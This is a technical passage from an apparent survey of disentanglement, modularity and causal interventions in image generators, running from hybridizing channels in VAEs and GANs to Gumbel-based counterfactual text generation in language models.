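The proof above works by showing that every combination is reachable, and Besserve and colleagues turn this property into a definition. They call a group of internal variables modular if the joint internal range is the Cartesian product of the group's range and the range of the remaining variables, meaning that every value of the group can occur with every value of the remaining variables. (The group's range appears twice in their Definition 4, but it is clear from the proofs that the second should be the range of the remaining variables.)

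In SEPARATE and DEPENDENT, the joint internal range is a full rectangle, so *v*₁ and *v*₂ are each modular. In SHARED, the joint range is a parallelogram that is not a product of the two variables' individual ranges, so neither variable is modular. The two together still form a modular group, but only trivially, because no other variables are left in the cut. The same is true of a whole cut in any network, so the definition is informative only when a cut divides into smaller modular groups.

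Proposition 2 states that any transformation applied to a modular group is disentangled if it stays within the group's range. Besserve and colleagues describe the proof only as a natural extension of the previous one, so here is the full argument. Let *u* be the group's values and *w* the values of the remaining variables, and let *S* be a continuous map from the group's range to itself. Inverting the internal map at any output in the output range gives (*w*, *u*). Then *S*(*u*) is in the group's range and *w* is in the range of the remaining variables. By the product condition, (*w*, *S*(*u*)) is in the joint internal range, so some latent input produces it, and the output computed from it is in the output range. The transformation is continuous because each of its steps is, and it changes only the group.

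Unlike Proposition 1, this proposition is useful in practice. One fact about the shape of the joint internal range determines whether the group can be changed on its own, for every intervention that gives the group values from its own range. For example, one can always insert a modular group's values from one picture into another.

Besserve and colleagues call a division of a layer into modular groups a disentangled representation. They add that a single neuron may be too small a unit, because neurons that always vary together are not modular individually, though they may be as a set.

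The product condition is hard to meet in a network with many more activations than latent inputs. If a group's values determine the latent input, they also determine all the other variables. Each value of the group then occurs with exactly one combination of the rest, and the condition fails unless the rest never vary. In the face generator with 128 latent inputs, a channel on the 8 by 8 grid has 64 activations, so three channels have more activations than there are latent inputs. It would be surprising if, after training, most latent inputs had no effect on a group of twenty channels. Exact modularity is probably rare in trained networks, so in practice one has to ask how badly a group violates it.

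Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derive the same product condition for learned representations of data rather than hidden layers, and they measure how far variables are from meeting it. To compute their independence-of-support score, they rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1, then take the distance from the joint range to the farthest point of the full product. SEPARATE and DEPENDENT score 0. SHARED scores about 0.45, and one of its two farthest points is the pair (0, 2) from the example above.

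### Independent inputs and dependent properties

The latent inputs are modular by construction. Any value of one can occur with any values of the others, so changing a single latent input is always safe. This raises the question of why we should look for modular groups among internal variables.

Besserve and colleagues point out that the latent inputs are statistically independent, while many properties of real data are not. Their example is skin colour and hair colour, which are strongly associated in photographs of people. If separate latent inputs controlled the two colours, the colours would be independent in the generated pictures. A generator that matches the photographs must therefore have at least one latent input that affects both. Further into the network, separate groups of channels might still encode the two colours, with the association coming from latent inputs that affect both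 groups.

The other argument is that independence doesn't determine a unique representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent latent inputs, there are infinitely many ways to mix them that leave their joint distribution unchanged, yet make a change in any one of the original inputs change all of the new ones.

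If the inputs *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent standard normal variables, rotating them gives another such pair, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. Independent uniform inputs can be converted to normal variables, rotated, and converted back. Raising *z*₁ from 0.5 to 0.84 while *z*₂ stays at 0.5 then moves both new uniform inputs from 0.5 to 0.76.

Given a generator whose inputs control separate properties, one can build a second generator that takes mixtures of those inputs and undoes the mixing as its first step. Both produce exactly the same distribution of pictures, so pictures alone cannot determine which generator a learning method should recover.

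The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Their experiments suggest that the methods of the time didn't exploit such structure reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

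I think both arguments are sound, but neither favours internal variables as clearly as it first seems to.

A result similar to the theorem of Locatello and colleagues holds for hidden layers. We can recode the internal variables of SEPARATE as *w*₁ := *z*₁ and *w*₂ := *z*₁ + 2*z*₂, with the output (*w*₁, *w*₂ − *w*₁, *w*₂). Every latent input gives the same output as before, but the possible values of *w*₂ now run from *w*₁ to *w*₁ + 2, so the joint internal range is a parallelogram and neither variable is modular. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but differ in which internal variables we can safely change. This means the data alone don't determine the modular groups, although a fixed network does.

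The argument from skin and hair colour is an objection to independent latent inputs, but designers can allow the inputs to be correlated. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) train encoders whose latent variables may be correlated as long as every pair of values remains possible. Across more than 20,000 models, this improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over earlier methods. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) reports an improvement from a similar training objective when the latent factors have common causes but every combination of their values can still occur.

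### Groups that are modular and dependent

Besserve and colleagues turn to internal variables to handle dependent properties, but their theorem does not cover them. The only condition they offer for faithfulness is that a group of variables and the rest of the layer have no common latent ancestor. The two are then functions of separate latent inputs, which are independent, so any group that meets the condition is statistically independent of everything else in the layer. Because skin colour and hair colour are dependent, one group for each could not meet it.

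It also doesn't apply to the networks they tested. Their VAE for faces begins with a fully connected layer, in which every latent input affects every unit, so all groups of channels share the same latent ancestors. They prove that the groups are modular only for a toy network that gives each group its own latent input.

The definition of a modular group doesn't have this limitation, as DEPENDENT shows. Its internal variables share the ancestor *z*₁ and are dependent. The median of *v*₂ is 1 when *z*₁ is 0, and 0.5 when *z*₁ is 1. Still, the joint internal range is the full rectangle. For instance, the latent input (1, 1) gives *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = 2.

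This suggests a weaker condition. Suppose the group shares some latent inputs with the rest and also has latent inputs of its own. If the shared inputs affect how often the group takes each value but never which values it can take, the group is modular. This is because, when the shared inputs are fixed to produce any given values of the rest, the group's own inputs can still bring it to any value in its range. In DEPENDENT, *z*₁ changes the odds for *v*₂ without ruling out any value, whereas in SHARED, *z*₁ = 0 rules out every value above 1.

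Wang and Jordan prove a statistical counterpart for features that don't cause one another but may have a hidden common cause. If the common cause never makes any value of a feature impossible, a requirement known as positivity, then every combination of values must be possible. The condition fails in their example of a data set of animal pictures, where whether the animal is a rabbit affects whether the background can be the sea, since rabbits cannot swim.

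### Possible, probable and sensible outputs

Besserve and colleagues also hope that interventions will let a generator extrapolate, for example by placing an object in front of a background it never had in the training data, "like an elephant in a china shop". This goal can conflict with faithfulness. If a generator matches the range of its training data exactly and the data contain no indoor elephants, no faithful intervention can put an elephant in a shop. Groups of variables for the animal and the background couldn't both be modular, because the generator couldn't produce some of their combinations.

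Real generators do not match their data exactly, and part of the mismatch is unavoidable when the data fall into separate clusters. A product of intervals is connected, and a continuous map sends it to a connected set, so the output range must also contain something between the clusters, as *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that the generator produces such outputs with positive probability. The output range can thus include both an elephant in a china shop and a blur halfway between an elephant and a teapot, and interventions that produce either one are equally faithful.

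The joint internal range also doesn't measure how probable each combination is. If we change the exponent in DEPENDENT from 1 + *z*₁ to 1 + 99*z*₁, the range remains the full rectangle, but *v*₂ exceeds 1 in half of samples when *z*₁ is 0 and in only about 0.7% when *z*₁ is 1. Both variables are still modular, yet inserting a typical *v*₂ from one picture into another can now produce a combination that the generator would almost never have made. Roth and colleagues make the same distinction with the example of a cow on sand, which is unlikely but possible. They also concede that assuming every combination is possible may be too strong when there are many factors, so their method only encourages this for pairs of factors.

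The toy generators show that we can sometimes give up faithfulness and rely on the later layers to do something sensible outside the joint internal range. The unfaithful output of SHARED was (0, 2, 2), which SEPARATE produces in a normal run. If SEPARATE describes the world and the training data lacked such cases, the unfaithful answer is correct. We cannot tell from the equations of SHARED whether it is.

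The extrapolation works here because the last step adds up separate contributions, (*v*₁, 0, *v*₁) from one variable and (0, *v*₂, *v*₂) from the other. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the true process and the learned decoder are both additive in this way, and some technical conditions hold, a decoder that reconstructs the training data perfectly is also correct on all new combinations of values that it has seen separately.

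The test used pictures of two balls at varying heights. The training set never showed both balls in the upper half, which removed a quarter of the possible combinations. An additive decoder could still generate pictures of the missing combinations, while a non-additive one couldn't. On those combinations, the score for how well the learned variables matched the true heights was 89.5 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for the non-additive one.

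Lachapelle and colleagues stress that disentanglement on the training data is not enough to generate new combinations of variables correctly. A decoder can separate the two balls perfectly on that data and still produce arbitrary images for new combinations, unless its form is restricted. Restricting it to be additive means it cannot draw one ball partly hidden behind another. Some new combinations may also not be reasonable pictures.

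Less restricted generators give mixed results. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simple synthetic shapes. A model trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels succeeded in every run at radii up to 24 pixels and failed in every run from 27 pixels. For unseen combinations of properties such as colour and shape, training on many different combinations helped more than having many examples of each. When one requested property was outside its training range, the others mostly stayed accurate, although an out-of-range position could also make size, rotation and shape inaccurate. The training objective also mattered in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), where models trained with continuous objectives handled unseen combinations but a model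 trained to predict discrete categories did not.

These experiments change the request given to the generator rather than its internal variables. They are still relevant to the hope of extrapolating because they show that a network's behaviour on new combinations depends heavily on the combinations it was trained on.

### Symmetries and independent mechanisms

Modularity in this sense depends only on the network, so a modular group could control half the hairstyle and half the background and still satisfy the product condition. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from the symmetries of the world, which are reversible transformations that leave something unchanged.

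Their example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally or vertically, reappearing on the opposite side when it crosses an edge, and can step through a circle of colours. None of this changes which object it is. The transformations form a symmetry group, which splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it has one part for each kind of transformation, and each kind changes only its own part. Moving or recolouring the object and then encoding the picture must also give the same result as encoding the picture and then making the corresponding change to the representation.

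This definition rules out some separations that look natural. Rotating an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Rotations in three dimensions therefore don't split into three independent parts, and a disentangled representation has to keep them together.

Besserve and colleagues regard the definition by Higgins and colleagues as a special case of their own, which allows any continuous transformation. The main difference is that every symmetry has an inverse, whereas a hard intervention erases the old value and so cannot be reversed. Even a shift may fail to be a symmetry when values are bounded. For example, adding 0.5 to *v*₂ in SEPARATE takes 1.8 to 2.3, which is out of range. The grid avoids this problem only because its edges wrap around. The definition by Higgins and colleagues is more restrictive, but it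 refers to the world. Someone still has to supply the split of the symmetry group, and they acknowledge that the group may also split in ways that mix colour with position.

Both approaches use the idea of a product. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) compares several definitions of disentanglement, including that of Higgins and colleagues, and finds that some seemingly different definitions describe the same product structures in different mathematical settings.

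Besserve and colleagues appeal to a causal idea, the principle of independent mechanisms. It holds that the mechanisms that generate data do not influence one another or carry information about one another, so one can change while the others stay the same. Even when the mechanisms are independent, the quantities they produce can depend on each other, as skin and hair colour do.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) shows how the principle would let one predict the result of a double experiment from single ones. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of some data with two components, where the first influences the second. Let *P*₁ be the distribution after a change to the first mechanism only, and *P*₂ the distribution after a change to the second only. If the changes don't interfere, the distribution after both is *P*₁*P*₂/*P*₀. This formula is exact, assuming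 every outcome is possible under all three distributions. Even then, ordinary diffusion models can fail badly when typical outcomes of the double change are rare under the single ones, because their training data has too few examples to estimate the distributions there.

Researchers can also change a mechanism in order to take a generator beyond its output range. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020) identifies the channels that affect hair in the last hidden layer of a face generator, then alters the weights that turn these channels into colours. The faces keep the shape of their haircuts but get fluorescent hair, which is at best very rare in the training photographs. This result was intended, although it counts as a failure by the standard of faithfulness.

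Whether such a change has the same effect as it would in the world depends on how the network divides the computation between its steps. In their example, a generator first marks two positions and then draws an eye at each. Stretching the pattern of positions moves the eyes apart, as in a wider face. But other pairs of steps fit the same data perfectly while doing part of the drawing in the first step, and stretching that step's output can then distort the eyes themselves. For a one-dimensional version, they prove that a solution gives the right set of stretched images only if its two steps match the true ones up to a constant factor. In toy examples, ordinary gradient descent could steer training away from these matching solutions, so they suggest enforcing the independence of mechanisms explicitly during training.

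## Experiments on image generators

The joint internal range of a trained network is too complicated to write down, so nobody can check from the weights alone whether a group of channels is modular. Besserve and colleagues instead copied groups of channels from one image's computation into another's and examined the resulting pictures. Diffusion models have since largely replaced the VAEs and GANs in these experiments, but the results still show how well the theory works in networks that don't meet its conditions.

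### Combining two images

Their procedure, which they call hybridization, has three steps:

1. Draw two latent inputs independently, run the generator on both, and store the activations of one layer.
2. Combine the chosen group's values from the second run with all the other channels' values from the first.
3. Run the rest of the network on this combination.

If the operation succeeds, the result is the first image with some features of the second. In research on causal abstraction, the same operation is called an "interchange intervention".

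Copied values are always in the group's range, because the group took them in a normal run. The experimenter therefore never has to describe that range. But there may still be no latent input that produces the copied values together with the other variables' values. Suppose we hybridize SHARED by copying *v*₂ from a second random run. The hybrid is in the output range only if the copied *v*₂ lies between *v*₁ and *v*₁ + 1. This happens for two thirds of random pairs, so one hybrid in three is unfaithful. In SEPARATE and DEPENDENT, every hybrid is faithful.

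### Grouping channels by where they act

A layer with 64 channels has about 18 quintillion possible groups, so Besserve and colleagues start with single channels. For each one, they hybridize many random pairs and average the absolute change in every pixel:

IM = average over *z*₁ and *z*₂ of | hybrid(*z*₁, *z*₂) − original(*z*₁) |

Without the absolute value, a channel that brightens a pixel in some pictures and darkens it in others could appear to have no effect. Averaging over the three colours then gives the channel's influence map, a greyscale picture that is brightest where swapping the channel changes the image most.

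To group the channels, the method first smooths each channel's map with a small sliding window, then sets the top quarter of its pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. It stacks the results into a matrix *S* with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates *S* by a product *WH* of two matrices without negative entries. Each row of *H* is a template picture, and the experimenter chooses the number of templates, *K*. *W* records how much of each template every map contains. Because templates can only be added together, they tend to come out as separate regions of the image. Each channel joins the cluster whose template has the largest weight in its map.

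The threshold removes all information about how strongly a channel affects the image and leaves every map with the same number of marked pixels. The clusters therefore depend only on location. If one channel controls the shape of the nose and another its colour, their maps will look the same and the method will put them in the same cluster.

### When the clustering finds the true groups

Besserve and colleagues prove that their method works for a toy network they call Model 1. It has *K* independent, uniformly distributed latent inputs, and each feeds its own group of at least two activations. Every activation is a random multiple of its group's latent input, passed through an increasing function such as a leaky ReLU. Each pixel is a weighted sum of activations. A group has random weights to the pixels in its own region and zero weights to all others. Regions may overlap, but every group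 must have at least one pixel that no other group affects.

By Proposition 3, two things then hold with probability one. First, each group is modular, which follows from the earlier result about latent ancestors because no two groups share a latent ancestor. Second, if we mark every pixel where a channel's influence is above zero, the resulting matrix has a unique factorization, up to trivial changes such as reordering the clusters, and this factorization recovers the groups.

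The second part is a modest result because recovering the groups doesn't require factorization. In Model 1, all activations in a group affect exactly the same pixels, so their marked maps are identical. Private pixels ensure that maps from different groups differ. We could therefore recover the groups by putting identical maps together.

The assumption of private pixels is reasonable for centred portraits. Besserve and colleagues have in mind a generator with one group for the object and one for the background, where the border of the picture never belongs to the object and the centre never belongs to the background. The assumption fails for properties that share a region, such as an object's shape and texture, and for lighting, which affects the whole picture.

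The requirement that weights outside a group's region be exactly zero is harder to meet. A channel's grid covers the entire picture, so swapping the channel usually changes almost every pixel at least slightly. Marking all pixels with non-zero influence would make the maps nearly identical. The 75th-percentile threshold avoids this in practice, but the proposition doesn't cover the use of such a threshold.

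Influence maps also rely on swapping single activations, which aren't modular when they always vary together, as they do within each group of Model 1. This causes no problem in Model 1 because the output is a plain sum. In a deep network, later layers may respond to the unusual combination of activations that a swap creates, and the map will then include this response.

### Three groups of channels in generated faces

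The first experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with aligned faces. The simplest generator was a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the training term that pushes the latent variables towards independence. With three clusters, the templates corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. Hybrids turned out as hoped. For example, copying the face group put the second person's features into the first picture, kept the first person's hair, and left no visible seam.

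To check that three clusters was a sensible choice, Besserve and colleagues randomly split the influence maps into thirds and ran the clustering twice, each time on two thirds, so the runs shared one third. With three clusters, the runs agreed on more than 90% of the labels in that third. Agreement dropped considerably with four. The templates from the two runs were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. The more common k-means method gave less stable clusters.

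These checks show that the maps reliably fall into three types. They don't test whether the groups are modular, and some individual maps spread over the regions of several clusters. Aligned portraits may also make the result easier to obtain, since the same pixels nearly always contain the same part of the head.

The clusters were harder to interpret in a DCGAN trained on the same photographs. Three clusters again seemed best, but one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including both hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, so a group of channels can produce convincing hybrids without corresponding to anything a person would name.

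The third face generator, a pretrained BEGAN, produced sharper images at a higher resolution. Its photographs were cropped more tightly, and only one cluster of channels was associated with hair and background. The second cluster affected the contours of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the third affected the eyelids and the shape of the face. Swapping channels in a single layer had little visible effect. Besserve and colleagues think this is most likely because BEGAN has more layers. It also has skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers and could weaken the effect of a swap in any one of them. Besserve and colleagues therefore swapped channels of the same cluster in two successive layers.

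Swapping channels in two layers complicates the link to the theory, because swapping those in the earlier layer also changes the unswapped channels in the later one. The same applies to any group of channels that spans different depths.

### What image quality says about faithfulness

Besserve and colleagues compared the BEGAN hybrids with other images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the internal features of a standard image classifier have more similar means and covariances across two sets of images. They used 10,000 images per set and scaled the distances so that the distance between real photographs and ordinary BEGAN samples was 1. The hybrids from the three clusters were 1.02, 1.14 and 1.16 from the real photographs, and 0.036, 0.093 and 0.097 from the ordinary samples.

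The hybrids were thus almost as realistic as ordinary samples, at least on average. The distance of 0.036 is harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include hybrids made with random groups of channels, or the distance between two separate batches of ordinary samples, which would show how much of the 0.036 is sampling noise. A group that barely changes the picture would also score very well.

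More importantly, FID compares whole sets of outputs, while faithfulness is a condition on each output. A third of the hybrids of SHARED are impossible outputs, yet the hybrids' average is exactly the same as in normal runs, and only the covariances differ. FID can also be high for a faithful intervention. If we set *v*₂ to 2 in every run of SEPARATE, every output stays in the output range, but the outputs vary much less than usual, so a measure based on covariances will show a large change.

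Judging hybrids by eye has a similar problem. The output range can exclude sensible pictures and include flawed ones, so a hybrid with a smeared background may still be faithful. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) labelled samples from three Progressive GANs, a widely studied design at the time, and found visible defects in 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms.

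Good hybrids are still some evidence that the groups don't interact strongly, since random swaps would otherwise probably ruin many pictures. The experiments make it likely that the later layers can produce good pictures from these combinations, which is useful for image editing but is a weaker property than modularity.

### Koalas, teddy bears and classifiers

The largest model in the study was BigGAN-deep, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Besserve and colleagues used it to make hybrids of different classes. The generator has 12 blocks of four convolutional layers each, and swapping channels in two successive layers of one block again worked better than swapping them in a single layer. During any intervention on this model, the later blocks also receive the latent input and the class label directly.

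Some hybrids of a cock and an ostrich had a new background but a very similar bird in front. In hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear, one group of channels produced a teddy bear in a tree, and another produced an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colours in front of a wooden indoor background. In his 2024 talk, Besserve said that several early layers separate object from background, while others separate shape from texture. He called the grouping "an approximate causal abstraction" because it treats many neurons as one larger variable.

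Besserve and colleagues then used the hybrids to test image classifiers. A teddy bear in a tree will mislead a classifier that relies on background, because the koalas in ImageNet are mostly in trees. They compared four pretrained networks on koala and teddy hybrids made at different depths. All four tended to recognize one of the two original classes more often when the swap was closer to the output, where it changes fewer pixels. For swaps in the fifth and sixth blocks, Inception-ResNet did better than the other three.

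This measure counts whichever of the two classes the network recognizes more often, so it doesn't show whether the network relies on the object or the background. For that, they looked at three hybrids that roughly show a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings:

| Classifier | First hybrid | Second hybrid | Third hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | koala | koala | koala |
| Inception V3 | koala | koala | teddy |
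| NASNet | koala | teddy | teddy |
| Inception-ResNet | koala | teddy | koala |

They conclude that NASNet is more robust to a change of context, but three pictures are too few to support a ranking. The right answer is also debatable when a hybrid may mix the textures of the two objects. The idea is still sound, because hybrids can supply many unusual combinations if someone checks what each picture shows.

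### Switching labelled channels off and on

*GAN Dissection*, by Bau and colleagues, appeared at almost the same time and starts from human concepts. The program that marked the trees in the church pictures can recognize several hundred kinds of object. Bau and colleagues score how well a channel matches a kind of object, such as tables, by dividing the area where its active region overlaps the tables by the total area the two cover. This ratio is 1 for a perfect match. One channel in a dining room generator scored 0.34 for tables of many shapes, materials and viewing angles.

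In a living room generator, almost no channels in the first layer matched objects, but many in layers 4 to 7 did. From layer 10 onwards, most matched materials, edges and colours. Human annotators gave a consistent name to 201 of the 512 channels in layer 4, and the program confidently labelled 154 of these. Most raters accepted 149 of the program's labels.

Because a match doesn't establish causation, Bau and colleagues also measured the average causal effect of a set of channels. This is the amount of the object in the picture with the channels forced on, minus the amount with them forced off. Channels forced off are set to zero, and channels forced on are set to their average activation at places where the object appears. They usually intervened on 20 of the 512 channels in a layer.

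In conference rooms, switching off the right 20 channels removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional in a scene, and chairs are close to essential in a conference room. Alternatively, the remaining 492 channels may also carry information about the chairs.

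They also used the method to repair defective images. By looking through the pictures that activated each channel most strongly, a person could find 20 channels associated with visible defects in about ten minutes. Switching these off lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14 on images where the channels had been highly active, while switching off 20 random channels gave an FID of 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time.

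The failed attempt to put a door in the sky provides evidence about modularity. Bau and colleagues followed the inserted activations through the later layers and found that these layers suppressed the disturbance, so it affected the final layers less near sky and trees than near buildings. The picture looks normal even though presumably no latent input produces strong door activations in the middle of the sky.

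### What later work confirmed and revised

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) confirmed the main results in a longer study. Switching off 20 tree channels removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Doors again appeared only in suitable places. The study also showed the limits of naming channels. One channel in a kitchen generator predicted with 78% accuracy whether a picture had a large window, but some pictures had windows even when the channel was inactive.

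Repairing defects turned out to be less reliable. Bau and colleagues had proposed an automatic version that picks the channels whose most strongly activating images have the worst FID. Tousi and colleagues compared it with two methods of their own on 1,000 defective images from each of three generators. One trains a classifier to locate the defects and switches off the channels that overlap with them most. The other weakens such channels gradually over several layers.

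| FID of defective images (lower is better) | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Automatic version of Bau and colleagues | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Classifier-based, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Classifier-based, several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |

The older method made the faces worse. Tousi and colleagues found that many channels have no single recognizable role and that several channels contribute to each kind of defect. Switching off more channels shrank a stain in the sky of one church picture but also damaged the trees and the building. Even their best method had side effects, such as removing a person's glasses or turning the head. Human raters judged only about half of the corrected pictures free of defects.

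StyleGAN, another face generator, often produced small circular blemishes. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) reports that switching off one channel moved the blemish in many images. The channel with the strongest abnormal region determined the blemish's location, so after that channel was switched off, another channel apparently determined it instead.

The most encouraging later results came from StyleGAN2, whose style vector sets one scaling factor for each channel of the synthesis network. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) changed these factors one at a time. Of the 6,048 factors that act on hidden channels in a face generator, 1,871 consistently affected one region of the picture. Many were very specific, with separate factors controlling whether an ear was visible, its shape, and whether it had an earring.

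Wu and colleagues also measured how exclusively each variable was associated with one of 31 facial attributes, with a maximum score of 1. The latent inputs scored 0.31, the style vector 0.54 and the scaling factors 0.75. This supports the expectation of Besserve and colleagues that variables inside a network can separate properties better than the latent inputs do. The score measures only association, because it is based on predicting attributes from the variables, but the edits to single scaling factors also support this expectation. The edits also show a limitation of influence maps, since a method that sorts channels only by location would put all the ear controls into one group.

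In VAEs, the measured effect of an intervention depends heavily on the values the experimenter inserts. A common test moves one latent variable from −3 to 3 and records the change in the output. If the variable normally has a standard deviation of 0.1, this test pushes it 30 standard deviations from its mean. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, calculate that the test then overstates the variable's influence about tenfold, assuming the decoder is roughly linear. They instead scale the range to each variable's usual spread. Hybridization deals with the problem by copying values that have actually occurred.

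### Has anyone tested modularity directly?

In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021), Leeb, Bauer, Besserve and Schölkopf replace one latent variable of a VAE with a random value, decode the result into a picture, and encode that picture again. If the VAE normally uses the new combination of values, the encoder should return roughly the same values. If not, the encoder tends to return the nearest combination that the VAE does use, so other latent variables change too.

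In a VAE with 24 latent variables, trained on pictures of simple coloured shapes, changing variable 20 also changed variable 4, but not the other way round. Two other variables together encoded the colour of the floor, and the encoded pictures formed ten separate clusters, one per colour. The VAE allowed values between the clusters but hardly ever used them. The method can reveal which variables the VAE doesn't use independently. However, it tests latent variables, not hidden channels, and it depends on the encoder being accurate for unusual pictures. Leeb and colleagues also applied it mainly to synthetic data.

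*Structure by Architecture* (2020) builds new latent inputs by taking each value from a different encoded picture, and notes that image quality falls when the latent variables are strongly correlated. Wu and colleagues did something similar further inside a network. StyleGAN2 normally sends the same style vector to all 18 layers of its synthesis network, but they gave each layer a different random one. Because one layer's vector normally determines all the others, the product condition fails as badly as it can, but the pictures were only "somewhat less natural" than usual. This is probably the clearest sign that acceptable hybrids don't imply modular groups.

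Some papers report a score called modularity that measures something else. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, change one property of an input picture at a time and record how all the neurons in a layer respond. Their score is high if different properties produce uncorrelated responses. Across 90 trained VAEs, it varied widely with the type of VAE and the data. On pictures of coloured shapes, it reached 0.80 in the latent layer of one type but was minimal in the early encoder and decoder layers of every type. The low scores cast some doubt on how specialized the hidden channels of VAEs are. They don't show whether the channels' values can be freely recombined, since some combinations of values may be forbidden even when the neurons respond to different properties.

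None of these studies tests whether the joint internal range of a hidden layer is a product. One way to test this is to make a hybrid and then search for a latent input that produces the same activations in a normal run. For the impossible hybrid of SHARED with *v*₁ = 0 and *v*₂ = 2, the search would end at *v*₁ = 0.5 and *v*₂ = 1.5, about 0.7 from the target. For any hybrid of SEPARATE, it could reach the target exactly. Comparing outputs instead of activations would test faithfulness. The search will never be perfect in a large generator, so the remaining error for a hybrid means little unless it is compared with the error for ordinary samples, which are known to have an exact answer.

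## Counterfactuals in language and diffusion models

The GANs and VAEs in the previous section draw all their random numbers before the network runs. A language model makes a new random draw for every token, and some diffusion models add new noise at every step. Each result then becomes part of the next input. If a language model samples "Paris" as its tenth token, it computes the probabilities for the eleventh from text that includes "Paris".

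An early change can affect all the text generated after it. If the altered model is run again with new random draws, the new text will also differ from the old partly by chance. A counterfactual therefore has to hold the randomness fixed, which requires defining exactly what that randomness consists of.

### Text as a function of logits and noise

At each position, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then samples a token from this distribution. A structural causal model must also specify which token each value of the random input produces, which this description leaves out.

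For each token *j*, the Gumbel-max trick draws a number *u*ⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes *g*ⱼ = −log(−log *u*ⱼ), which follows the standard Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the token with the largest ℓⱼ + *g*ⱼ, where ℓⱼ is the logit of token *j*.

To see that this gives the right probabilities, let *E*ⱼ = −log *u*ⱼ, which has the distribution of a waiting time for an event that occurs once per unit of time on average. Since *g*ⱼ = −log *E*ⱼ, the token with the largest ℓⱼ + *g*ⱼ is the one with the smallest *E*ⱼ/exp(ℓⱼ), and this ratio is the waiting time for an event with rate exp(ℓⱼ). If several such events are independent, the probability that a given one occurs first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. Log probabilities can replace logits because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

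In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use the Gumbel-max trick to write a language model as a structural causal model. The exogenous variables are the Gumbel numbers, one for each vocabulary token at each position. The endogenous variables are the logits, the emitted tokens and the weights. Including the weights makes it possible to intervene on them. Because a text has no maximum length, the paper extends the usual definition of a structural causal model to infinitely many variables, as long as no variable has an infinite chain of causes.

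The prompt and the noise together determine the text. The noise therefore serves the same role as the latent input in an image generator, but there is far more of it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a text of 25 tokens uses 3.2 million random numbers.

The result still isn't a causal generative model in the sense of Besserve and colleagues, because picking the largest score is discontinuous and different noise values can produce the same text. The question of what a text would have been under an intervention can therefore have several answers, each with its own probability.

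### Recovering the noise behind a text

Someone who generates a text can keep the noise used to sample it. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save memory by storing only the random number generator's state at each position, from which they can regenerate the noise.

For a text with unknown noise, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values from their distribution given that they produced this text. They call this hindsight sampling. At each position it works as follows:

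1. Run the original model on the preceding tokens and compute the log probability of every possible next token.
2. Draw the winning score, which belongs to the observed token, from the standard Gumbel distribution.
3. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its log probability and cut off at the winning score.
4. Subtract each token's log probability from its score, which leaves the noise.

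The second step relies on the fact that, in the race between waiting times, the time of the first arrival is independent of which token arrives first. The winning score therefore has the same distribution whichever token wins. Once the text is known, the noise at each position is also independent of the noise at the others, so one can treat each position separately.

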